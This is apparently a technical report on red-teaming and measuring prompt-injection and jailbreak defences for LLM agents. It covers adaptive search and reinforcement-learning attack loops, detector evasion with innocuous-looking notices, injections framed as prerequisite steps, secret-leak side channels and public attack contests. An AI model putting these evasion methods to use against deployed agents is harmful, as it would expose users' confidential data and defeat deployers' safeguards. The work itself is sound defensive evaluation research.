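The recipient rule stops attacks from strangers with almost no help from the other layers. With the rule off, a routine-looking request from a stranger succeeds 39 times, even though the detector and the trained model are still working. The rule does nothing against attacks from someone the user has answered before. The model's training stops most of those attacks, and the detector adds little. If the team had tested only strangers, it would have seen no thefts in 400 runs with all layers on, and might have shipped the product.

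The developer then tightens the rule so that the assistant can write to outsiders only if the user names them in the request. The team reruns the old attacks to confirm that the fix works, and the harmless tasks to see what it broke. The request to tell regular collaborators about next week's holiday now fails, because some of them work elsewhere and the user did not name them. The developer might have the assistant ask the user to confirm those recipients, but this brings back the problem of tired users who approve everything.

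A retest needs more than the old attacks, because the team wrote those for the old rule. Testers need time to attack the new rule. They also need fresh held-out tasks if the developers have studied the failures on the original set. CAISI made a similar point a year after its study, calling security evaluations "a continuously moving target" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

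### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each email has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (p = 0.005), an attacker who sends 200 emails has a 1 − 0.995^200 chance of at least one success, or about 63%. If the company notices the attack and blocks it after five emails, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Monitoring can therefore protect users without making any single email less likely to succeed, as long as the attacker cannot start again from a new address.

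The formula shows that CAISI's five attacks, whose average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, must have been very unequal. If each had succeeded 57% of the time, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100%. Since the average was 80%, at least one attack must have had an 80% chance or less of succeeding within 25 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its chance on each was about 6% or less.

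Many combinations of task success rates fit CAISI's two averages. For illustration, rates of 93% on three tasks and 2.7% on two would average 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The three easy attacks would nearly always succeed on the first attempt, while the two hard ones would rarely do so but would succeed about half the time over 25 attempts. If the hard attacks are also the most damaging, a test that allows only one attempt misses most of the danger.

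The formula is only valid if attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A model set to always give its most likely output will tend to respond to identical emails in the same way, so sending an email 25 times may achieve little more than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### What zero successes can show

If n independent trials produce no successes, the usual 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which all n trials would fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

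In the hypothetical test, the first two attack types produced no thefts in 400 runs with all layers on, so the upper bound on the theft rate is 3/400, or 0.75%. That bound may be too low, because the runs covered only 20 tasks, each repeated ten times with each of the two attacks. If the result depends mostly on the task, each attack has had closer to 20 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 3/20, or 15%.

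The bound also applies only to attacks sampled in the same way as those tested. A request from a known correspondent succeeded in 41 of 200 runs against the same defences. This weakness would not have shown up in tests that used only emails from strangers, however many runs they included.

The stopping rule also matters. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and each test run consists of 200 attempts. A run has about a 37% chance of being clean, meaning that no attempt succeeds. If the team makes a trivial change after each failed run and reruns the test, it has about a 75% chance of seeing a clean run within three runs, even if none of the changes helped. The report should therefore include every run.

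### When the judge is wrong

The budget test is easy to judge because the only question is whether a planted figure leaves the company. Most jailbreak tests are harder to judge because someone has to decide whether a reply gives real help with something forbidden. Researchers usually use another language model for this because people are slow and expensive.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes change the score. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

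ta + f(1 − a).

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look easier to break. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The paper also notes a similar problem in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

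False successes matter most when real ones are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of those successes (t) and 3% of the failures (f), the reported rate is about 3.9%, and roughly three-quarters of the reported successes are false. A team that knows t and f can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f)/(t − f). To estimate t and f, people have to label a sample of the replies that the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed, separately for each system.

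*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 replies that people had labelled, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the set lacked the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to disputed replies, which determine whether a new attack looks better than an old one, and does not mean that judges are wrong half the time overall.

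A bad judge inflates the measured success rate most for attacks that generate many replies. Best-of-N, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested, makes random changes to the characters in a request, up to 10,000 times in that study, and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, an attack that generates 200 replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if every reply is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. This correction accounts for false successes but not for real ones that the judge missed.

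### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often measure different things. They compare this to finding that more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, which would not show that the new treatment is better.

A study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival called GCG. For GCG, they judged one reply to each request. For their own method, they generated 392 replies under different settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that. Even a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The comparison therefore could not show which method was better.

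Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 forbidden requests published by Chu and colleagues to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study scored 88%, though with a different judge. These models are obsolete, but a new attack that gets many attempts should still have to outperform simply repeating the request.

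Some of the requests were not clearly forbidden. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

CAISI's 11% and 81% success rates can be compared fairly because they come from different attacks on the same agent and the same kind of task. The 81% should not be compared with the LLMail-Inject contest, where about 1.4% of distinct prompts succeeded, because the contest figure includes every failed draft that contestants submitted, while CAISI's is for the strongest finished attack.

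To compare two attack success rates, a reader needs to know the attacker's goals, the number of attempts, the injection point, the system prompt, and how often the judge errs on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They do not object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

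### What scanning tools automate

Sending thousands of test messages by hand is tedious, so testers use automated scanners. *garak* (2024) describes an open-source scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and analyses the responses. In garak, a generator connects to the system under test, probes send it prompts, buffs alter those prompts, and detectors analyse the replies. These detectors are what this report calls judges, and they do not protect the application. A harness decides which probes to run and passes each reply to the right detectors.

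*PyRIT* (2024) presents Microsoft's toolkit, which works with many models and platforms and can search for new jailbreaks as well as run benchmarks. Microsoft's red team had already used it in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that the toolkit let the team add automated support to what had been fully manual work. Running tests at scale also let the team estimate how likely a failure was. For agents, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-made version of the benchmark that includes the extensions from CAISI's joint exercise.

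*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security company NVISO, describes a test of a chatbot that the company deliberately built to be weak. The chatbot could fetch company documents and send email, and the model itself decided which users were allowed to do so. A tool called promptfoo used one language model to write attacks and another to grade the chatbot's replies. According to the grading model, the chatbot passed 93.33% of the cases. A manual review found a successful attack that the grading model had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%.

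If each case counts for 6.67 percentage points, the run had 15 cases. Two breaks in 15 are consistent with a true break rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. When NVISO had the tool revise its attacks repeatedly, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, which is four breaks instead of two. The revisions probably helped, but a difference of two cases could be luck, and NVISO cautions that the results are probabilistic.

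The grader also relied on the wrong evidence in at least one case. It recorded a break because the reply appeared to contain a restricted document, but language models sometimes invent documents. A log of tool calls would have been better evidence that the chatbot had fetched one. Someone has to connect the scanner to the right log before it can make this check.

A team testing an email assistant would have to write most of the test itself. A general scanner doesn't come with details such as that the budget is confidential, that Dana is the new accountant, or that a message to a former client counts as a leak. The team has to build a realistic mailbox, plant the attack in an email rather than in the chat window, and write the program that checks outgoing mail. It also needs its own harmless tasks and a ranking of which failures would do the most harm. Scanners can revise attacks automatically,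 but designing an attack that exploits a particular defence often takes someone who has studied it.

People also have to interpret the results. In NVISO's chatbot, no code checked the user's permissions, and a single successful attack was enough to reveal this flaw. Training the model to refuse more often might have raised the pass rate to 99%, but the right fix was to add the missing check.

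## Controlled experiments with fixed and adaptive attacks

CAISI's figures of 11% and 81% came from a single agent. To learn whether published defences resist attacks better, researchers test each one first with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones. The main experiment of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published at USENIX Security in 2026. It tests 12 defences, including protective prompts, trained models, detectors and hidden-signal checks.

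### How an automated attacker searches

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next ones. Against the email assistant, a candidate might be a planted email that asks for the budget. An email the assistant ignores would score low. One that makes the assistant open the budget but not send it would score higher, and the next candidates would build on it.

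The score has to measure partial progress, because if it records only success or failure, every early candidate scores zero and the attacker is guessing at random. The four versions of the loop differ mainly in how they score candidates and what they do with the scores.

The gradient version adapts the method that broke the image classifiers, and it needs access to the model's internals. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the program estimates which replacement tokens should help and then tests them. GCG, a well-known attack of this type, tunes a string of 20 tokens over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used GCG against only one defence.

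In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model that is trained as it attacks. It sends a candidate, sees the response and the score, and tries again, for five attempts per session. The program runs 32 sessions for each test case, then adjusts the model's weights to favour proposals like those that scored well. The attacker model had no safety training, and it received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Its early proposals against Data Sentinel all failed. Midway through training, a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how the defence works.

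The search version works like selective breeding and does not change the attacker model's weights. It keeps a pool of earlier candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro sees a sample of them with the target's responses and writes eight new variants at a time. Another language model rates each result from 1 to 10. The pool reserves places for candidates of different lengths and kinds, which keeps the search from settling on one idea too early. Each test case had a limit of 800 queries.

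People can run the same loop by hand, through trial and error. Nasr and colleagues held a contest to measure how well they do it.

An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score in ways that show nothing about the defence. One that was meant to make a model print a particular phrase did this by repeating the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

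### The twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested seven add-on defences with the search version on 80 AgentDojo cases, pairing each defence with several models. The table gives results for two of the models. "Fixed" is the success rate of one attack template from AgentDojo, and "search" is the share of cases in which the program found at least one working attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
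|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden signal) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

For the two prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues highlight a rise in attack success rate from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under search-based attacks. The 1% comes only from Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed even the fixed attack's success rate. The successful attacks often presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request at the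 end of the prompt doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

The third prompting defence, RPO, uses an optimisation program to write a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%.

Defences that relied on training did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Successful attacks usually looked like instructions from the developer, which fits Ye and colleagues' evidence that models infer a text's role partly from its style. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early adversarial training for image classifiers, which also used attacks prepared in advance. Those classifiers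 became more robust only when training generated new attacks against the current model at each step.

Three of the four detectors failed in at least 90% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, and many of the successful attacks read like dull office notices about a logging rule or an out-of-date attendee list. PIGuard failed in 71% of cases, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

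The hidden-signal checks failed too. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence. MELON repeats the run with a summarising task. When the attacker had this information, it wrote injections that applied only when the assistant was not summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the check and make the model do a different job, such as classifying messages as spam or non-spam when the user had asked whether their tone was positive. The attack achieved over 80% accuracy on the substituted job, about the same as with no defence.

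The results on GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. AgentDojo's template never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so a static test would have given every product in the table a perfect score. The search attack did get past the defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. That 28-point gap over 80 cases is probably not all luck, although the search results vary a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise the success rate on this model too.

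Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly followed the original paper's test for each defence and used whichever attack they thought most likely to work, so Circuit Breakers' 100% on forbidden requests and PIGuard's 71% on hijacked agents do not show which defence is stronger. The rows of the table are easier to compare because they share a benchmark and an attack method, but the study was not designed to find the best defence.

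They left out CaMeL and similar designs, whose fixed plans would have made most of the 80 attacks fail automatically. Testing these designs fairly would require tasks in which the plan depends partly on the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking defences that act outside the model. The attacker knows the policy and may try to forge the labels on data or persuade the user to approve an action. The paper says the outcome of such a test is unknown, and that the field would be repeating its mistake if these defences failed as the earlier ones did.

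### People against the search program

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted more than 500 participants. Participants wrote text that AgentDojo inserted into its simulated mailboxes and other data, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so people kept shortening attacks that already worked.

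At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran once, so Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

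The program was about as good as a dedicated contestant, and the crowd did better because of its variety. A company that runs one automated search against its email assistant has tested it against roughly one capable attacker. Other attackers may find failures that the search misses.

### More attempts or better attempts

The search could try 800 candidates while the static test used a single template, so some of the difference in their results must come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, broke an old model just by repeating plain requests. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of adaptation from the effect of more attempts in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

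Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one, the defending model recommends whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers every reply, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

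Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, for 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded against the three defenders in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests. By the fifteenth round, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

They then held the number of attempts at 15 and varied only whether the attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker had actually repaired the code that the defender approved, but the difference is still large without them, at 11 wins to none. In these scenarios, the attacker's success therefore depended on learning from the replies.

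Memory also helped the defender. In a related test with three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender could not see earlier rounds and in 31% when it could. An email assistant that handles each message in isolation lacks this advantage.

These results bear on the most common complaint about Nasr and colleagues' study, that few real attackers have so much computing power. They allowed the large budget on purpose, but the search rarely needed all of it. Among the cases that succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Someone with a subscription to the email assistant could make that many attempts by hand in a few days.

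The more generous assumption is that the attacker gets feedback from the agent's responses and, for detectors, a confidence score. An outsider who practises on their own account can't be sure that the attack will still work in someone else's mailbox. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful message sequences, 67% worked again on the same model, but only 12% worked on the other two models.

### Other defences and stronger attackers

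In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, published some months before Nasr and colleagues' study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50% against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven of the same defences as Nasr and colleagues, including Spotlighting, PIGuard and MELON, and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. On a small Llama model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

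The smaller gap is consistent with the earlier results. The study that found it compared adaptive attacks with the best of several fixed ones, which raises the baseline, and it used general-purpose attack programs that revised their text based on the outcome. Adaptive attacks still did better on both models. The size of the gap depends on the strength of both the fixed and the adaptive attacks, so no single multiplier can convert a fixed-attack score into an adaptive one.

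*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight defences on the same 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacker first rewrites an injection in ten styles, for example as an author's note or a system update. If none works, it makes the text subtler if it was detected, or the demand more forceful if the model ignored it. A small open model with 4 billion parameters does the rewriting.

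The PISanitizer defence removes suspected injections from a document before the model reads it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 4% or 11% of the time, depending on the template, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 22% or 27% with fixed attacks to 79% with the adaptive attack. SecAlign++, a trained model, resisted the attacks much better, with the rate rising from 4% or 7% to 21%, but it scored 58% on ordinary tasks, compared with 74% for the undefended model. Only Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks, but it also rejected so much harmless material that it scored 15% on ordinary tasks.

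Geng and colleagues also tried an attack that contains no command. When an assistant answers questions from retrieved documents, an attacker can plant a document with a false answer. This worked 81% of the time with no defence, 58% with SecAlign++ and 81% with PIGuard. There was no injected instruction for either defence to detect. To stop the attack, a defence would have to determine which document was true, and few applications have any way to check.

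Designers of new defences have begun to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that filters out passages unrelated to the user's question, and an attack that tries to defeat it by planting two on-topic passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on long ones. This is better evidence than a static test, but the designers tested one way around the filter that they had thought of themselves, rather than searching for others.

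*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that as models improved, static attacks stopped working on the leading ones around mid-2025. By late 2026, even attacks collected from human contests rarely worked on the best models. The Google DeepMind team asked whether prompt injection had been solved or whether the attackers had become too weak to find the remaining failures.

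Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker out of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a different strategy, and agents post notes for their teammates and can see the best candidate injections found by any team. Each agent can test 20 candidates, for a total of 320. The target is a model that has just finished a job such as booking a tutoring session, and the injected text tries to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. The goals are deliberately harmless because the experiment is meant to measure only whether the model accepts the injected instruction. A model that had accepted an instruction to steal a file might still refuse to carry it out because it recognises theft.

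With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each resisted attacks in only 1% of 100 scenarios. Three Gemini Flash models resisted in 1% to 10%. Gemini 4 Argon resisted its own attacks in 66% of scenarios, and in 87% when the attacker was limited to 150 queries.

At 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon had resisted attacks from weaker Gemini models in at least 99% of scenarios. Testing with only those attackers would have made it look practically immune. A resistance score therefore applies to a particular pairing of defender and attacker, and it can become outdated when a better attacker appears, even if the defender hasn't changed. Google had also switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so these figures describe the models alone, not its products.

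### The output filter that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one defence did not break. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker, playing the user, then tried to extract them. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, kept the five most successful each time, and drew on more than 40 strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off.

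The nine configurations were an undefended chatbot, six single defences, all six together, and all but the output filter. The single defences were rules in the prompt, an input filter, markers around the user's text, a ranking of instructions by priority, security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt, and an output filter. The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt.

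The undefended chatbot soon revealed its whole prompt. The input filter failed in round 39, the rules in the prompt in round 49, the markers in round 84, the priority ranking in round 247 and the repeated rules in round 277. Failure means a leak score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which in practice required all three secrets in one reply. The scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would have been misleading. After 25 rounds, for example, the repeated rules had leaked nothing worse than a fragment of the instructions.

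Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the output filter, used alone or with the other defences, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. When they removed the filter and left the other defences in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a complete secret.

Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, because the model itself is under attack. They give three sound reasons for the output filter's success: no argument can persuade it, it always treats the same reply the same way, and it only has to look for a short list of known strings, whereas an input filter has no such list.

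The 15,000 attacks support this argument less than they seem to. The filter blocked replies that contained exact pieces of the system prompt, and the judge counted only such replies as leaks, so the filter would already have blocked almost anything the judge could have recognised. The result of zero leaks therefore shows mainly that the filter's code worked. If the model had spelled out a token letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the reply could have passed the filter, and the judge would have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss encoded and paraphrased leaks, and suggest adding a second evaluator that looks at meaning.

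Even exact matching can miss leaks. Jain and colleagues' main checks searched for protected values in particular parts of a reply and skipped text that appeared to be a refusal. They counted 108 successful attacks in 945 contests, while a broader scan of everything the models wrote found 152. Some of the extra detections were only repetitions of something the attacker had supplied, so 152 may be too high. In one scenario, though, the main check missed a leaked email address because the address contained a word that the check treated as a sign of refusal. A product's filter could easily have the same kinds of gap.

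A filter that rejects a reply exactly when it contains part of a secret can also leak that secret, because an attacker who can choose what the model writes may learn something from each rejection. Blocked runs in CaMeL revealed one bit at a time in much the same way. Deep and colleagues saw attackers use the chatbot's refusals similarly. The filter may also block legitimate replies, since a helpful answer may well repeat a phrase from the developer's instructions, but the paper does not report how many it blocked. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

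The result should carry over to other things that code can identify exactly, such as a password, a customer's card number or the recipient of an email. It carries over less well to the confidential budget, because code can search for the planted test figure but not for every sentence that would reveal to a competitor that the company is short of money. A developer can protect credentials more simply, as Deep and colleagues also suggest, by keeping them out of the prompt and letting a separate service use them, so that the model has none to reveal.

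Harmful content is different because nobody can list every string that would help someone make a weapon. The same instructions can appear in any language, as a story or as computer code, and each step may be harmless alone. A filter therefore has to judge meaning, which in practice requires a trained classifier. Like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, such a classifier can make mistakes that an attacker can search for. It still has one of the advantages that Deep and colleagues describe, because it runs outside the model and the attacker can reach it only through the model's output. The 15,000 attacks do not show how much this helps, and finding out would require tests of real output-safety filters.

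### From laboratory failures to real attacks

A vendor that claims its detector stops prompt injection has to explain why Nasr and colleagues' 90% result doesn't apply to it, even though their attacker had unusual help. But the 90% does not mean that nine in ten real attacks would succeed. The number of thefts from users of the email assistant depends on how many people try, how often the assistant opens their messages, how likely each message is to work, and whether anyone notices in time. Laboratory experiments estimate only how likely a message is to work, and only for test cases that researchers picked because the results would be informative. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios until attacks could succeed over several rounds, and the same models would have had different scores with easier or harder scenarios.

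In Kurakin and colleagues' study, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash differed widely between two sets of conditions. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the attack succeeded in about 89% of the study's own scenarios within 150 queries. A version of the attack was also run on 80 AgentDojo cases with the same two models. This time the goals were harmful, Google's surrounding defences were on and the budget was 25 queries, and the attack succeeded in 6 cases, or 7.5%. Because several conditions changed at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Neither figure is the true vulnerability of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the rate in a customer's own application would probably differ from both.

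Real attackers may do worse than those in experiments. Many will copy an old injection from the internet, and a detector that fails against a determined search may still stop nearly all of those. Some will do better, because they have months to work, can combine several models with their own ideas, and need only one victim. Experiments don't measure how many attackers there are of each kind, so a company has to check its own logs to learn how often its assistant is attacked and how often the attacks work.

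## Public attack competitions

When a company asks its own staff to attack its email assistant, they tend to think of similar attacks. A public competition lets anyone try and pays for attacks that work. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their search program, the participants together broke more scenarios than any single person who attempted them all. The participants also faced a harder test than the program, because their attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

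Another reason to hold competitions, according to CAISI, is that leading models increasingly resist known attacks. Testing them with a fixed list of attacks therefore reveals less, whereas people keep inventing new attacks and adjusting them to the target. Organisers can also record every attempt and use the records to build later tests.

Prizes affect which attacks people look for. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 per challenge for the shortest working attack. A prize for the most successes rewards people who find one good trick and repeat it. Contest attacks are therefore not a random sample of the attacks real attackers might use, and the success rate depends partly on the rules.

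### Early contests

In HackAPrompt, which Schulhoff and colleagues described in 2023, participants tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, prompts and classifiers protected a secret in a model's instructions, and players tried to extract it. Players of Tensor Trust wrote prompts to guard their own virtual bank accounts and tried to break into other players'. A 2024 capture-the-flag contest also let people submit defences and attacks.

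Abdelnabi and colleagues list more than 600,000 attacks from HackAPrompt and 279,000 from Gandalf. The models used in these contests are obsolete, and the contests covered only direct attacks, in which the attacker types straight into the prompt. Contestants won by getting the model to print something, and did not have to get an email past a detector or make an agent take an action.

### LLMail-Inject

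In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition, 839 participants sent 461,640 malicious emails to a simulated assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. On the easier levels, the assistant always read the attacker's email. On others, the user asked about a particular topic, and the attacker had to write an email that the assistant's search would pick out. On the last type of level, the attacker's email also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in somebody else's email and send it to the attacker.

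The organisers combined these tasks with two small models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and five defences. Four were Spotlighting, TaskTracker, Microsoft's production classifier Prompt Shield, and a language model instructed to look for injections. The fifth combined the other four. This gave 40 levels in the first phase.

Participants knew how the defences worked, but they didn't know the system prompt, Spotlighting's exact markers or the name of the email tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but after each attempt the website showed whether the search had found the email, whether a detector had caught it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message to the right address. Someone attacking a real mailbox would rarely get such detailed feedback.

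Less than 1% of the 371,000 first-phase submissions succeeded. Detectors caught about seven in eight of those that would otherwise have worked.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated how many of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it. When GPT-4o-mini guarded the profit forecast, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the language-model detector. Only 17% beat all the defences combined.

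For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, strengthened the prompts and added a blocklist that recognised paraphrases of first-phase attacks. Nobody then beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on. It is unclear which changes mattered, because they were made together and the number of participants also fell from 621 to 218. The attacks had probably improved too, since the original text classifier caught 60% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool but only 43% of those from the second phase.

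The combined defences also raised false alarms. With the contest's settings, at least one detector flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 emails from Enron, a former energy company whose staff email is public. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this rate too high for a product without further tuning.

Microsoft released every submission, along with the level, the time, an anonymous team number and the stages the email passed. Researchers can use this record to trace how a team revised an attack. They can also train a detector on some teams' emails and test it on other teams' emails, which makes near-copies less likely to appear in both sets.

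Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on other models, without detectors, and counted how often each model called the email tool. The rates were 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini, 32% for MetaSecAlign and 23% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. MetaSecAlign had scored below 5% on older benchmarks built from a few attack templates. When a language model reworded the attacks to make GPT-4o delete calendar entries, 45% of the reworded attacks worked.

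Attackers can also base new attacks on old ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on a catalogue of techniques from successful second-phase attacks. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so an attacker who did would probably do better.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

LLMail-Inject tested many defences around two models and one kind of agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long challenge that instead covered 22 models and 44 scenarios. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

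Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant for a 14-year-old, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. In another, a user tried to obtain a different patient's medical records. The challenge included both direct attacks by users and indirect attacks by outsiders. Automated judges gave a quick verdict, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK and US government institutes.

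Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose where to spend their effort, but the size of the gap suggests that the models were much worse at resisting instructions in outside material than at resisting rule-breaking requests from the user.

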